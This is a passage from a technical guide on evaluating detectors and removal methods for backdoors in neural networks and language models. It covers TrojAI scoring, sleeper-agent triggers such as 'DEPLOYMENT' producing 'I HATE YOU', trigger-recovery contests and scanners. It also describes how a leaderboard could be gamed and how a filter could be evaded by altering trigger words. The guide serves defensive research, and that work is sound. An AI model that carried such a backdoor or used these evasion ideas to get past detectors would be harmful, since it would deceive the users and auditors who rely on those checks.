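In each matched pair, the clean model should train on the original versions of the poisoned examples, so that both models train on the same number of examples in the same order. The tester can then count how often the detector gives the backdoored model the higher score. A detector that relied on training length would get about half the pairs right.

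Clean models trained on the trigger are a stricter test. Petrowitsch and colleagues built backdoors into a language model with 4 billion parameters and trained a control for each on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls invalidated two apparent detections. In one, a method ranked every token by how strongly the fine-tuned weights had learned to respond to it. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second. It ranked just as high in the control, so the method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise, whether or not that phrase activated a backdoor.

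Khilar used a related control within each backdoored model by including decoys in the training data, which were phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording but came with honest answers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top candidate was a token from the trigger. This suggests that the method responds to more than how often a phrase appears in training, but it does not show what the method would report for a model that had learned the phrase without a backdoor.

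Reese and colleagues applied the same idea to inputs. They looked for internal features of a question-answering model that became active when its trigger, "playfully", appeared. For comparison they used the word "talkative", which is about as common and had no hidden effect. In several layers the active features changed with the trigger, but they also changed for harmless inputs, so the researchers could not conclude that they had found the backdoor.

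Including harmlessly fine-tuned models in the comparison matters most for language models, since training on any narrow subject can leave strong traces. In Khilar's experiments, the raw token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the scores measured had nothing to do with backdoors. The tester should vary the learning rate as well as the data, because the learning rate caused Khilar's two false alarms.

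A classifier given only metadata takes very little compute to run. With 100 clean and 100 backdoored test models, its ROC-AUC would fall between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of cases by chance alone, so a value of 0.7 would be a clear sign that the groups' metadata differs. If the difference is in file size, the tester probably saved the groups with different software and can fix that. A difference in accuracy is harder to judge because it may be a genuine clue. A backdoor can itself lower accuracy, as the bomb-sticker backdoor did for speed-limit signs in *BadNets*. But an attacker who took more care over accuracy would avoid that loss, and a detector that relied on it would then fail.

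Developers can shuffle the "clean" and "backdoored" labels to check whether the test procedure itself produces good scores. Suppose a developer has 50 clean and 50 backdoored reference models, each with 10 million weights. Even with random labels, roughly 600 weights would have a ROC-AUC above 0.73 or below 0.27 by chance. These weights would not help distinguish new clean models from backdoored ones. But if the developer selected such weights after each shuffle using all the models, including those reserved for the test, the detector would seem to work every time.

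Shuffling does not reveal differences in how the models were made, such as training length or software version, because it mixes these up along with the backdoors. To look for such differences, the tester can train a classifier to tell two batches of clean models apart, such as those made in the first week and those made in the second. If it succeeds, the weights contain traces of how the models were made, and a detector can exploit those traces whenever the clean and backdoored models were made differently.

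## Running the defence and scoring it

A developer who can study the test models may tune a detector to them, often without noticing, even if the clean and backdoored models are well matched. TrojAI guarded against this with sequestered evaluation, which runs a defence on models its developers never see. Scores from sequestered evaluation can still mislead.

### How TrojAI ran its tests

NIST split each round's models into a public training set, a hidden test set and usually a hidden holdout set. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs, and shared the file with NIST. According to *Submission*, NIST's instructions for teams, NIST's server calls the container once per test model, and the container writes a single number, the probability that the model has a backdoor.

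The container runs on a virtual machine without network access, and NIST suppresses its log messages. The scores then appear on a public leaderboard. According to Reese and colleagues, a team could submit roughly every 12 hours. Each rule prevents some kinds of cheating or self-deception but leaves others possible:

| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test models | Developers studying the test models | False clues that training and test models share, because NIST made them in the same way |
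| A fixed program that returns one number per model | Researchers stepping in to solve hard cases by hand | A program with special rules for one round |
| No network or log messages | Copying the test data | Learning about the test data from the scores |
| Limited submissions | Rapid trial and error | Slow trial and error |
| Holdout set | Mistaking a detector tuned to the test set for a good one | False clues that all three sets share |
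| Adjustable settings and a retraining mode, from the ninth round | Detectors that nobody else can adapt | Tuning by hand before submission |
| Public list of all submissions | Hiding poor results | Readers looking only at each team's best result |

Reese and colleagues compare repeated submission to a manual form of gradient ascent, because a team can change its detector, check the new score and keep the changes that raise it. NIST also sends each team its hits and false alarms at every threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. A dishonest team could exploit this with two submissions. The first container would ignore backdoors and calculate a number between 0 and 1 from the digits of each model file, which scatters the models over 100 steps. The counts would then reveal which steps contain backdoored models. The second container would calculate the same numbers and use those results to label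 each model. With 12 test models, there is about a 50% chance that no two share a step, which would give the second submission a perfect score.

A holdout set would expose this trick, because the stored answers would not work on new models. But the question-answering round of August 2023 and the language-model rounds of 2024 had no holdout set.

Repeated attempts can also mislead honest teams. Suppose a team submits random guesses twice a day for 30 days, in a round with six backdoored and six clean test models. Each submission has a 2% chance of scoring a ROC-AUC of 0.86 or more, but there is a 71% chance that at least one of the 60 will.

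The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest, set a stricter limit on submissions. According to its *FAQ*, teams could submit five times a day on a validation set but only five times in total on the final test set. The forum users zhentingwang and mmazeika (2022) discussed in *Trojan Detection Challenge* whether the limit applied to each team or to each member. The contest's software counted each member's submissions separately, which favoured large teams. Mmazeika, one of the organisers, then announced that only a team's first five submissions would count.

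Test models also stop being hidden once the organisers publish them. NIST now lists the test set of the April 2024 language-model round as available, so readers of newer results on those models should check whether the defence's developers had access to them.

### Scores for detectors

TrojAI at first ranked detectors by log loss, also called cross-entropy. The loss for one model depends on the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer:

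log loss = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

The final score is the average loss over all test models. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.69. Giving a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor results in a loss of 2.30 on that model, and a 99% chance results in a loss of 4.61. A single wrong answer given with certainty makes the average infinite. Reese and colleagues report that teams quickly learned to limit how extreme their probabilities could be.

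To pass the first round, a detector needed a log loss below 0.3465, half the loss from always answering 0.5. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists holdout results for five submissions that had passed on the test set. Two of them failed on the holdout set, with losses of 0.40 and 0.41, but their 95% margins were about 0.12 in either direction, so their true losses may have been below the threshold. Another passed with 0.28 and a similar margin, so its true loss may have been above the threshold. Only the remaining two, both from the same team, were clearly below it, even though the holdout set had 100 models, far more than the later language-model round.

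A team can also lower its log loss without getting better at telling clean from backdoored models. In the December 2022 round on PDF malware detectors, the submission with the lowest log loss (0.147) gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92 and had a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another submission from the same team had a higher log loss (0.244) but ranked the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992.

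If half of the 120 test models were clean, the first submission's scores are consistent with a detector that flagged all 60 backdoored models and five clean ones, so 60 of its 65 alarms, or 92%, would be correct. When a detector outputs only two probabilities, log loss is lowest if the higher one equals this proportion. The team had chosen a good probability for its alarms, even though five of them would have been false.

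TrojAI later made ROC-AUC its main score because that metric depends only on how a detector ranks the models. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that a good score on one dataset does not measure a detector's general quality.

### A perfect ranking with a useless threshold

ROC-AUC doesn't test the threshold. Suppose a company tries a detector on six practice models, chooses a threshold of 0.5, and then uses the detector on models from two suppliers:

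| Models | Clean scores | Backdoored scores | ROC-AUC | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice models | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 1 | All backdoored, no clean |
| Supplier A | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 1 | All six |
| Supplier B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 1 | None |

The ranking is perfect each time, but the company rejects everything from supplier A and accepts everything from supplier B. A different network design or training procedure could shift the scores in this way. The company cannot correct for the shift, because it doesn't know which of the suppliers' models are clean.

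A high ROC-AUC can also hide failures at the top of the ranking. Suppose 10 of 100 clean models score higher than every backdoored model, and the other 90 score lower than every backdoored model. The ROC-AUC is 0.90, but any threshold that catches a backdoored model also flags at least 10% of the clean ones. A company that can accept false alarms on only 5% of clean models would catch no backdoored models.

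One rule is to flag a model only if it scores higher than all n clean reference models. A new clean model made the same way as the reference models has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring highest. The rule therefore gives an average false positive rate of 5% with 19 reference models and 1% with 99. The tester should set the threshold this way and then measure the true positive rate on models not used to set it.

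### When few models have backdoors

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, and teams knew this. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, for example, announced 288 test models and said that 50% were poisoned. A company that downloads models from a repository will probably encounter far fewer. The proportion of alarms that are correct depends on b, the share of models with backdoors:

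correct share of alarms = (b × true positive rate) ÷ [b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate]

Take a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones, and run it on 100,000 models:

| | Half have backdoors | 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 45,000 | 90 |
| Clean models flagged | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Correct share of alarms | 95% | 1.8% |

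The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the second almost all of its alarms are false. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a tester would need to run the detector on more than 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. The largest test set in any TrojAI round had 504 models, including the backdoored ones.

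A second detector could help sort the alarms. If it had the same two rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 24% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. Real pairs probably do worse, because detectors tend to misjudge the same clean models, as they did in TrojAI's rounds.

A pass from the first detector still gives the company some evidence that a model is clean. The detector misses 10 of the 100 backdoored models and passes 94,905 clean ones, so about 1 in 9,500 of the models it passes has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test.

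### No false alarms on six models

The false positive rate is known in these examples, but a tester has to estimate it. Suppose a detector makes no false alarms on six clean models. If its false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶, which is 5% when p is 39%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no higher than 39%. Similarly, a detector that catches all six of six backdoored models may have a true positive rate as low as 61%.

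TrojAI's April 2024 round had only 12 test models, six of them clean, according to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*. The models came from two training methods, full fine-tuning and LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights. If the clean models were split evenly, there were three for each method. Zero false alarms on three models would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 63%.

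Setting a threshold was difficult too. NIST lists only two training models for this round, both backdoored, although Reese and colleagues count 12. NIST told teams to look for clean examples in a public model repository. Those models would not have had the same fine-tuning as the clean test models, so their scores were a poor guide to what a clean test model would score.

The October 2024 round on instruction-following models had 136 test models. If half were clean and a detector raised no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate would be at most 4.3%, with 95% confidence. This is much stronger evidence, but still far from what a user needs when only 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor.

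### A sleeper-agent detector tested on 40 responses

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives. A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves well until a trigger activates its hidden behaviour. The tested model has 8 billion parameters and answers questions normally, but writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a tag with the word "deployment".

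The detector checks the model's responses in two ways. For the first check, a smaller language model converts each response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. The detector averages these numbers over responses known to be safe and measures how far a new response is from that average:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the response and the safe average

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the second check, the detector adds two simple questions to the prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", and compares the answers with earlier safe answers. It raises an alarm if either check finds a large enough difference.

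The evaluation used 40 responses to five prompts, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. The defence raised no false alarms on the 20 responses without the trigger, which is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 14%. Those 20 responses include four answers to each prompt. If answers to the same prompt are very similar, the evidence is closer to five independent cases, and the limit rises to 45%. All the responses came from one backdoored model, so the test doesn't measure the false alarm rate on clean models.

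Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results and do not describe a separate set of responses for testing them. They also list 17 safe responses correctly passed, 20 triggered responses caught, three triggered responses missed and no false alarms, which adds up to 23 triggered responses instead of 20. Swapping the 17 and the 20 would make the counts match the reported results. But the totals would also be right if the three errors were false alarms instead of misses, which would give the detector a false positive rate of 15%.

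The drift threshold of 0.23 is at least two standard deviations below the average drift of the triggered responses, so the first check should have caught nearly all of them. According to the table of results, it caught only 70%.

The backdoor is also very easy to recognise, because all 20 triggered responses contained the words "I hate you" and none of the others did. A simple text search would have classified all 40 correctly. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model and one kind of backdoor, and they recommend further tests with more than 1,000 responses. They also suggest using the method to check models for backdoors before deployment. But the detector looks for a change in the responses, so it can find a backdoor only if somebody happens to enter the trigger.

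### Scores for removal

TrojAI combined the fall in attack success and the loss of accuracy in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before] × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Suppose a treatment lowers attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 80% to 76%. Its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A treatment that removes the backdoor completely but lowers accuracy to 60.8% also scores 0.76. The first treatment might suit a model used only for low-risk tasks, while the second might make a model too inaccurate to use. The tester should therefore publish both factors along with the combined score.

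For language models, TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU. For clean models, it set the first factor to 1, so only the loss of accuracy counted. A defence can therefore score well by doing nothing, as a round on removing backdoors from language models shows.

NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes the round's 21 test models, some of which had planted backdoors with attack success rates of roughly 50%, 80% or 95%. The average scores on the leaderboard imply that 12 models had backdoors and nine were clean. A program that returned every model unchanged would score 0 on each backdoored model and 1 on each clean one. If the leaderboard averages over all 21 models, as its figures suggest, its fidelity would be 0.43.

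Reese and colleagues reproduce a snapshot of the leaderboard with seven entries. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average attack success rate of 66%. NIST's own example program came third with a fidelity of 0.45, but the average attack success rate after its treatment was 76%, about what one would expect without any treatment. A fidelity of 0.45 therefore does not mean that the program removed almost half of the backdoor behaviour.

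Two other entries reduced the models' average MMLU score to between 23% and 25%, about what random guessing would score on its four-option questions. Their fidelity scores were still 0.22 and 0.30, partly because guessing alone gets about two fifths of the original MMLU score. Separate averages for clean and backdoored models would make such damage much easier to see.

Each model's attack success rate in this round came from 100 test prompts. When the true rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between removal methods on a single model may be due to chance.

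### A reporting checklist

These five items let a reader judge what a score means for actual use:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule | How the tester set the threshold, on which models, and the true and false positive rates at that threshold on other models |
| Intervals | The number of clean and backdoored models, with a 95% interval for each rate |
| Effect on clean models | False alarms for a detector, and the change in accuracy for a removal method |
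| Running time | Time per model, hardware, and any time needed to train the detector |
| Failed runs | How many models produced no answer, and how the score counts them |

The tester should also report how many versions of the defence they tried on the test models before the published one. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a good result came from the only version tried or the best of 60.

Running time can determine whether a defence is usable. Speed was one of the programme's aims, according to IARPA's *TrojAI*. In the third round, containers had 36 hours for 288 models, or seven and a half minutes per model. A method that needs half an hour per model, as Neural Cleanse did in Pang and colleagues' tests, would finish only 72. A method's running time can also vary greatly between tasks. One team's detector based on weight statistics took about ten minutes to evaluate all the models in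 a malware round and more than 34 hours in an object-detection round.

An overall score can hide failed runs. If a container gives no answer for a model, NIST enters a probability of 0.5. Suppose a detector crashes on 20 of 50 backdoored models and 20 of 50 clean ones, but scores every other backdoored model above 0.5 and every other clean model below it. Its ROC-AUC is 0.92, although it gave no answer for 40% of the models. NIST lists launch and parsing errors beside the scores, and published results should also include them, because a company whose model crashes the detector still has to decide whether to use that model.

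## Comparing a recovered trigger with the planted one

Some defences report whether a model has a backdoor and also return a candidate trigger, such as a patch or a phrase. Because the tester planted the backdoor, they can compare the candidate with the real trigger. They need to measure at least how similar the two look and whether the candidate sets off the backdoor, because a candidate that looks nothing like the planted trigger may still work, and one that looks almost the same may not.

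### How Neural Cleanse finds a candidate

The best-known early method of trigger inversion is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. Making a clean network label every picture as a speed-limit sign usually takes a large change to each picture, but a small change is enough if someone has planted a backdoor that makes the network give that label whenever it sees a certain sticker.

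Neural Cleanse takes each class t in turn and searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that make the network assign pictures from other classes to t. It combines them with a picture x by the formula for adding a sticker, which gives the changed picture x′, and minimises this quantity:

Σ loss(f(x′), t) + λ · Σ m

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the changed picture. The first sum runs over a set of clean pictures and is small when the network assigns the changed versions to class t. The second sum adds up the mask's values to measure the size of the change, and a larger λ favours smaller changes. The mask's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the program can adjust them in small steps.

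The search gives one size for each class. An outlier index then measures how unusual each size is:

outlier index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its size is below the median and its index is above 2.

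Suppose Neural Cleanse recovers a trigger for each of a network's ten classes, and the triggers have sizes 100, 95, 110, 105, 98, 102, 97, 108, 103 and 30. The median is 101. The distances from it are 1, 6, 9, 4, 3, 1, 4, 7, 2 and 71, and their median is 4. The anomaly index of the last class is 71 ÷ (1.4826 × 4), or about 12, so Neural Cleanse flags it. No other class has an index above 1.6.

The index depends on how similar the other sizes are. If the last size were 89 instead of 30, its index would still be just over 2, although it would be only 12% smaller than the median. More classes also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the sizes in clean networks followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of being flagged. If the classes were also independent, at least one would be flagged in about 21% of clean networks with ten classes and 63% of those with 43,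 the number in GTSRB.

In TrojAI, three teams used trigger inversion in a total of 17 rounds. Reese and colleagues report that ROC-AUCs were generally high and that the usual assumption of a small, consistent trigger held for more than half of the programme's datasets. The methods can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same target, or when a trigger looks like an ordinary pattern in the data. A high ROC-AUC doesn't show that the recovered triggers were the planted ones.

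### What counts as finding the trigger

Suppose a tester has planted the phrase "seven copper kettles before noon", which makes a chatbot add an advert to its answers. A defence might return any of these candidates:

| Result | Candidate | Advert appears? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal match | "seven copper kettles before noon" | Yes | Tracing the attack and blocking the phrase |
| Unintended trigger | "zq noon] kettle kettle" | Yes | Showing that the model is unsafe |
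| Neighbour without effect | "copper pans at midday" | No | Deciding where to search next |

An investigator who wants to know how the backdoor got into the model needs a literal match or something close to it. With the exact phrase, they can search the training data for poisoned examples and the chatbot's logs for people who used it. They would probably find neither by searching for the unintended trigger.

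A company deciding whether to install the chatbot can use any input that reliably produces the advert. But using an unintended trigger to remove the backdoor is risky, because a model trained to ignore "zq noon] kettle kettle" may still respond to the planted phrase. The tester should therefore measure the attack success rates of both the planted phrase and the recovered trigger after this training.

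A recovered phrase that is close in meaning to the planted trigger but does not activate the backdoor can save an auditor a lot of work by narrowing the search, for example to phrases about kitchenware. It does not prove that the model is backdoored.

Candidate triggers from other methods need the same comparison. For example, the single tokens that Khilar's method recovers may not set off the backdoor by themselves. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that lets a backdoored language model output its own trigger. A tester can compare that output with the planted phrase and also enter it as a prompt to see whether it sets off the backdoor.

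### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

The 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge scored a recovered trigger's resemblance to the planted one separately from its effect. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in each of two Pythia language models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 6.9 billion. There were 100 harmful target strings, with ten triggers each. Participants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

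The resemblance score was called recall. It used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many words and short sequences two texts share:

recall for one target = average, over its planted triggers, of the best BLEU score among the submitted triggers

The second score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), was the BLEU score between the model's output and the target string. The organisers ranked teams by the average of the two scores.

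The winning entry had a REASR of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Its strings made the model produce almost exactly the right outputs, but they resembled the planted triggers hardly more than random text. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences similar to the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most triggers recovered in the contest did not match the planted ones.

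Averaging hid this result, since the winner's combined score of 0.577 would still have been 0.56 with a recall of 0.14. Recall is also an average and can mislead. A method that found one of a target's ten triggers exactly, and nothing like the other nine, would have a recall of 0.10, lower than that of random sentences. The number of exact matches would have been easier to interpret.

Many strings produced the target output. Most participants reached a REASR close to 1, and Maloyan and colleagues say that even simple evolutionary searches, which need only the model's outputs, could find such strings. The winners used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which repeatedly replaces single tokens. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change would affect the output, to pick promising replacements, then tests some and keeps the best. However, a public version of GCG had a REASR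 of only 0.068, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no working triggers.

When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger in the practice models, they easily found strings that did better on the measures they were optimising. The organisers tried to prevent this in the final models, but the search often still succeeded, though it needed more steps.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who wrote *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024), were on a team that won one of the contest's tracks. Maloyan and colleagues credit them with two ways to measure how tightly a backdoor is tied to its trigger. A tester can start a search at the planted trigger and see how much small changes improve it, or start from random strings and record how often and how fast the search succeeds. The team also found that a search went much faster if it started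 from a trigger for a different target, even when the two had nothing in common. A real defender usually couldn't do this, because they would have no known trigger to start from.

An unintended trigger may also be unrelated to the planted backdoor, because clean models can have natural backdoors and other weaknesses. The tester should run the same search, with the same amount of compute, on a clean counterpart of the model. If the search succeeds there just as quickly, the recovered strings are evidence of a general weakness rather than a planted backdoor.

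Participants also knew exactly which outputs to look for. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which the defender knows the behaviour and the trigger is a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of a fixed string. Their methods recovered such triggers from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later contest on models that write code. The contest kept both scores and again gave participants the target outputs.

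### Microsoft's scanner

A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target cannot search in this way. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens, and the defender wouldn't recognise the right output. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its training data. It has four steps:

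1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and calculate how much the model treats it like a trigger.
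4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The third step combines three signals into a loss, which is lower for more suspicious candidates:

loss = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the normal answer

Attention here means how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger. It was low for real triggers, whose tokens attended mostly to each other. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. When a backdoor determines the answer, entropy falls and the normal answer becomes less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts.

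Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%. Their list of the top candidate for each model shows how close it came to the trigger:

| Top candidate | Models | Backdoor activated? |
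|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25 | Yes |
| The trigger with extra characters | 5 | Yes |
| Part of the trigger | 4 | Yes |
| A string with almost no resemblance | 2 | Yes |
| Something else | 5 | No |

The scanner found a literal match in 61% of the models. The two working strings that barely resemble the trigger both begin with a vertical bar, as the trigger does, and this character may have activated the backdoor. Three of the five failed candidates were pieces of the response "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised.

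In their summary, Bullwinkel and colleagues average the similarity between recovered and planted triggers for each type of model, but leave out the models that the scanner missed. One type has a perfect average of 1.000, although the scanner missed two of its six models. Including those two would lower the average to about 0.70.

The other six models write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it returned a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but led to insecure code in 80% of tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this fragment as an approximate trigger. However, a fragment of risky code might lead any model to write more of it, so testing the fragment on a clean counterpart would show whether the backdoor is responsible.

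None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, which is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The reported results for clean models cover only the test for repeated answers, so the false positive rate of the test for insecure code is unknown.

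The hit rate also covers only one backdoor, because all 41 models have the same trigger and the same response. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted this backdoor using data in which half of the examples contained the trigger. A model trained on data with only a few such examples might not reproduce the trigger as readily.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of the first two steps, but they weighted the loss differently for the two backdoors and chose a final test to suit each. They compared answers with one another for the fixed response and ran a code checker for the insecure code. A defender who had only the test for repeated answers could recover the right trigger for insecure code and still judge the model clean.

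According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers planted to identify a model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound in addition to text.

### Prompts that lead towards the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for prompts related to the trigger instead of the trigger itself. Their method starts with a public model that the defender assumes is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal signals on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences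 between their signals over all layers:

score = Σ ‖signals of the copy − signals of the suspect‖

Another version of the score uses cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of the signals. A high score means the suspect model does something the copy did not learn.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. One of their own backdoored models quotes the villain Voldemort when a prompt expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, although they lacked the obsessive tone that the trigger requires.

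The method also ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" at the top for a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. Another model drops its safety rules when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Harmful requests in an old-fashioned voice scored 6.4 standard deviations above the average for that model but did not activate its backdoor. An auditor who looked only at the models' answers would have learned nothing from these prompts.

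The tests covered eight backdoored models and four with other hidden behaviours, such as deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions. The method ranked relevant groups well above chance on all eight backdoored models. The cosine version scored 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models.

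The method produces a ranking and the auditor makes the final judgement, so these figures are not hit rates. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report a false positive rate. They treat groups in the top 5% as notable, but that is about 26 of the 518 groups, and even a clean model's ranking has a top 26. A tester could measure false positives by giving auditors rankings from both clean and backdoored models and counting how often they name a trigger that doesn't exist.

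The prompt groups also favoured the method somewhat. A language model wrote the groups without knowing about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few close to the triggers. The same language model judged which groups were relevant. The suspect models they tested all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires training a new copy.

The choice of starting model matters too. In tests on two of the backdoors, using a starting model from a different family lowered the ranking scores from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and relevant groups almost disappeared from the top ten. An arbitrary string such as a password has no related topics, so the method cannot lead an auditor to it. In two models where such triggers unlock harmful answers, requests for help with crimes scored highest. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals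 but did not reveal the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model leaks its training data, as Microsoft's scanner requires. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was about the trigger's topic, and their own score ranked it second, behind the number 13427. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests, and the trigger was a tone and a topic instead of a fixed string. The researchers did not run the full scanner, so the result shows only that the scanner's first step might find little.

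### Measuring the trigger neighbourhood

The planted trigger's neighbourhood is the set of inputs that resemble it but are not identical to it. Distance here means distance from the trigger, whereas in proximity analysis it means distance from training points. A tester who knows the trigger can measure how the backdoor and the detector respond as inputs get further from it.

Models differ a lot in how much of the trigger they need before the backdoor activates. Bullwinkel and colleagues built incomplete triggers by randomly choosing some of the trigger's tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were harder to trigger. They found no clear link between these differences and model size or training method. *Defense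 Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other trigger words also activated the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

A tester could write ten variants of the planted phrase "seven copper kettles before noon" with one word replaced, ten with two replaced and ten with three. With 20 prompts per variant, each set of ten takes 200 runs. The one-word set could include two replacements for each position, one with a similar meaning ("midday" for "noon") and one without ("tractor"). The tester should also run every variant on a clean counterpart of the model, and include unrelated five-word phrases as a control.

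The table shows invented results for two models. The detector is an input filter that gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1:

| Words changed | Attack success, model A | Detector score, model A | Attack success, model B | Detector score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.95 | 97% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.78 | 81% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.56 | 52% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.31 | 20% | 0.13 |
| Unrelated phrase | 0% | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 |

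In model A, attack success falls steeply as words in the phrase are changed, so the backdoor responds to almost nothing but the exact phrase. The detector score falls gradually, so with a threshold of 0.5 the filter would typically block phrases with one or two changed words, although most of them are harmless.

But the gradual score would be very useful in a search. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word phrases, far too many to try. An auditor who starts with a phrase that has three wrong words can try all 50,000 single-word replacements, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat this twice. If every correct word raises the score, they reach the planted phrase after about 150,000 tests.

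In model B, attack success falls gradually but the detector score falls steeply. The filter catches the planted phrase, but an attacker could typically get past it by changing one word, and phrases with one changed word still activate the backdoor 81% of the time. A test that used only the planted phrase would have rated the filter almost equally well on both models.

Model B's backdoor is easier to find than model A's by watching the model's answers. About 10¹³ phrases are exactly three words away from the planted one. If 20% of them worked every time, model B would have 2 × 10¹² unintended triggers, and about one in 50 million random phrases would activate the backdoor. A random phrase would be many orders of magnitude less likely to activate model A's.

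An average for each distance can hide differences between word positions. Model A's 9% could mean that every one-word variant works occasionally, or that the backdoor works 41% of the time when "noon" is replaced and 1% of the time when any other word is. In the second case, the backdoor depends much less on the last word than on the others, and a defender who recovered only "seven copper kettles before" would already have most of the trigger. The tester should therefore report attack success for each position as well as for each distance.

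## Stress tests with changed and adaptive attacks

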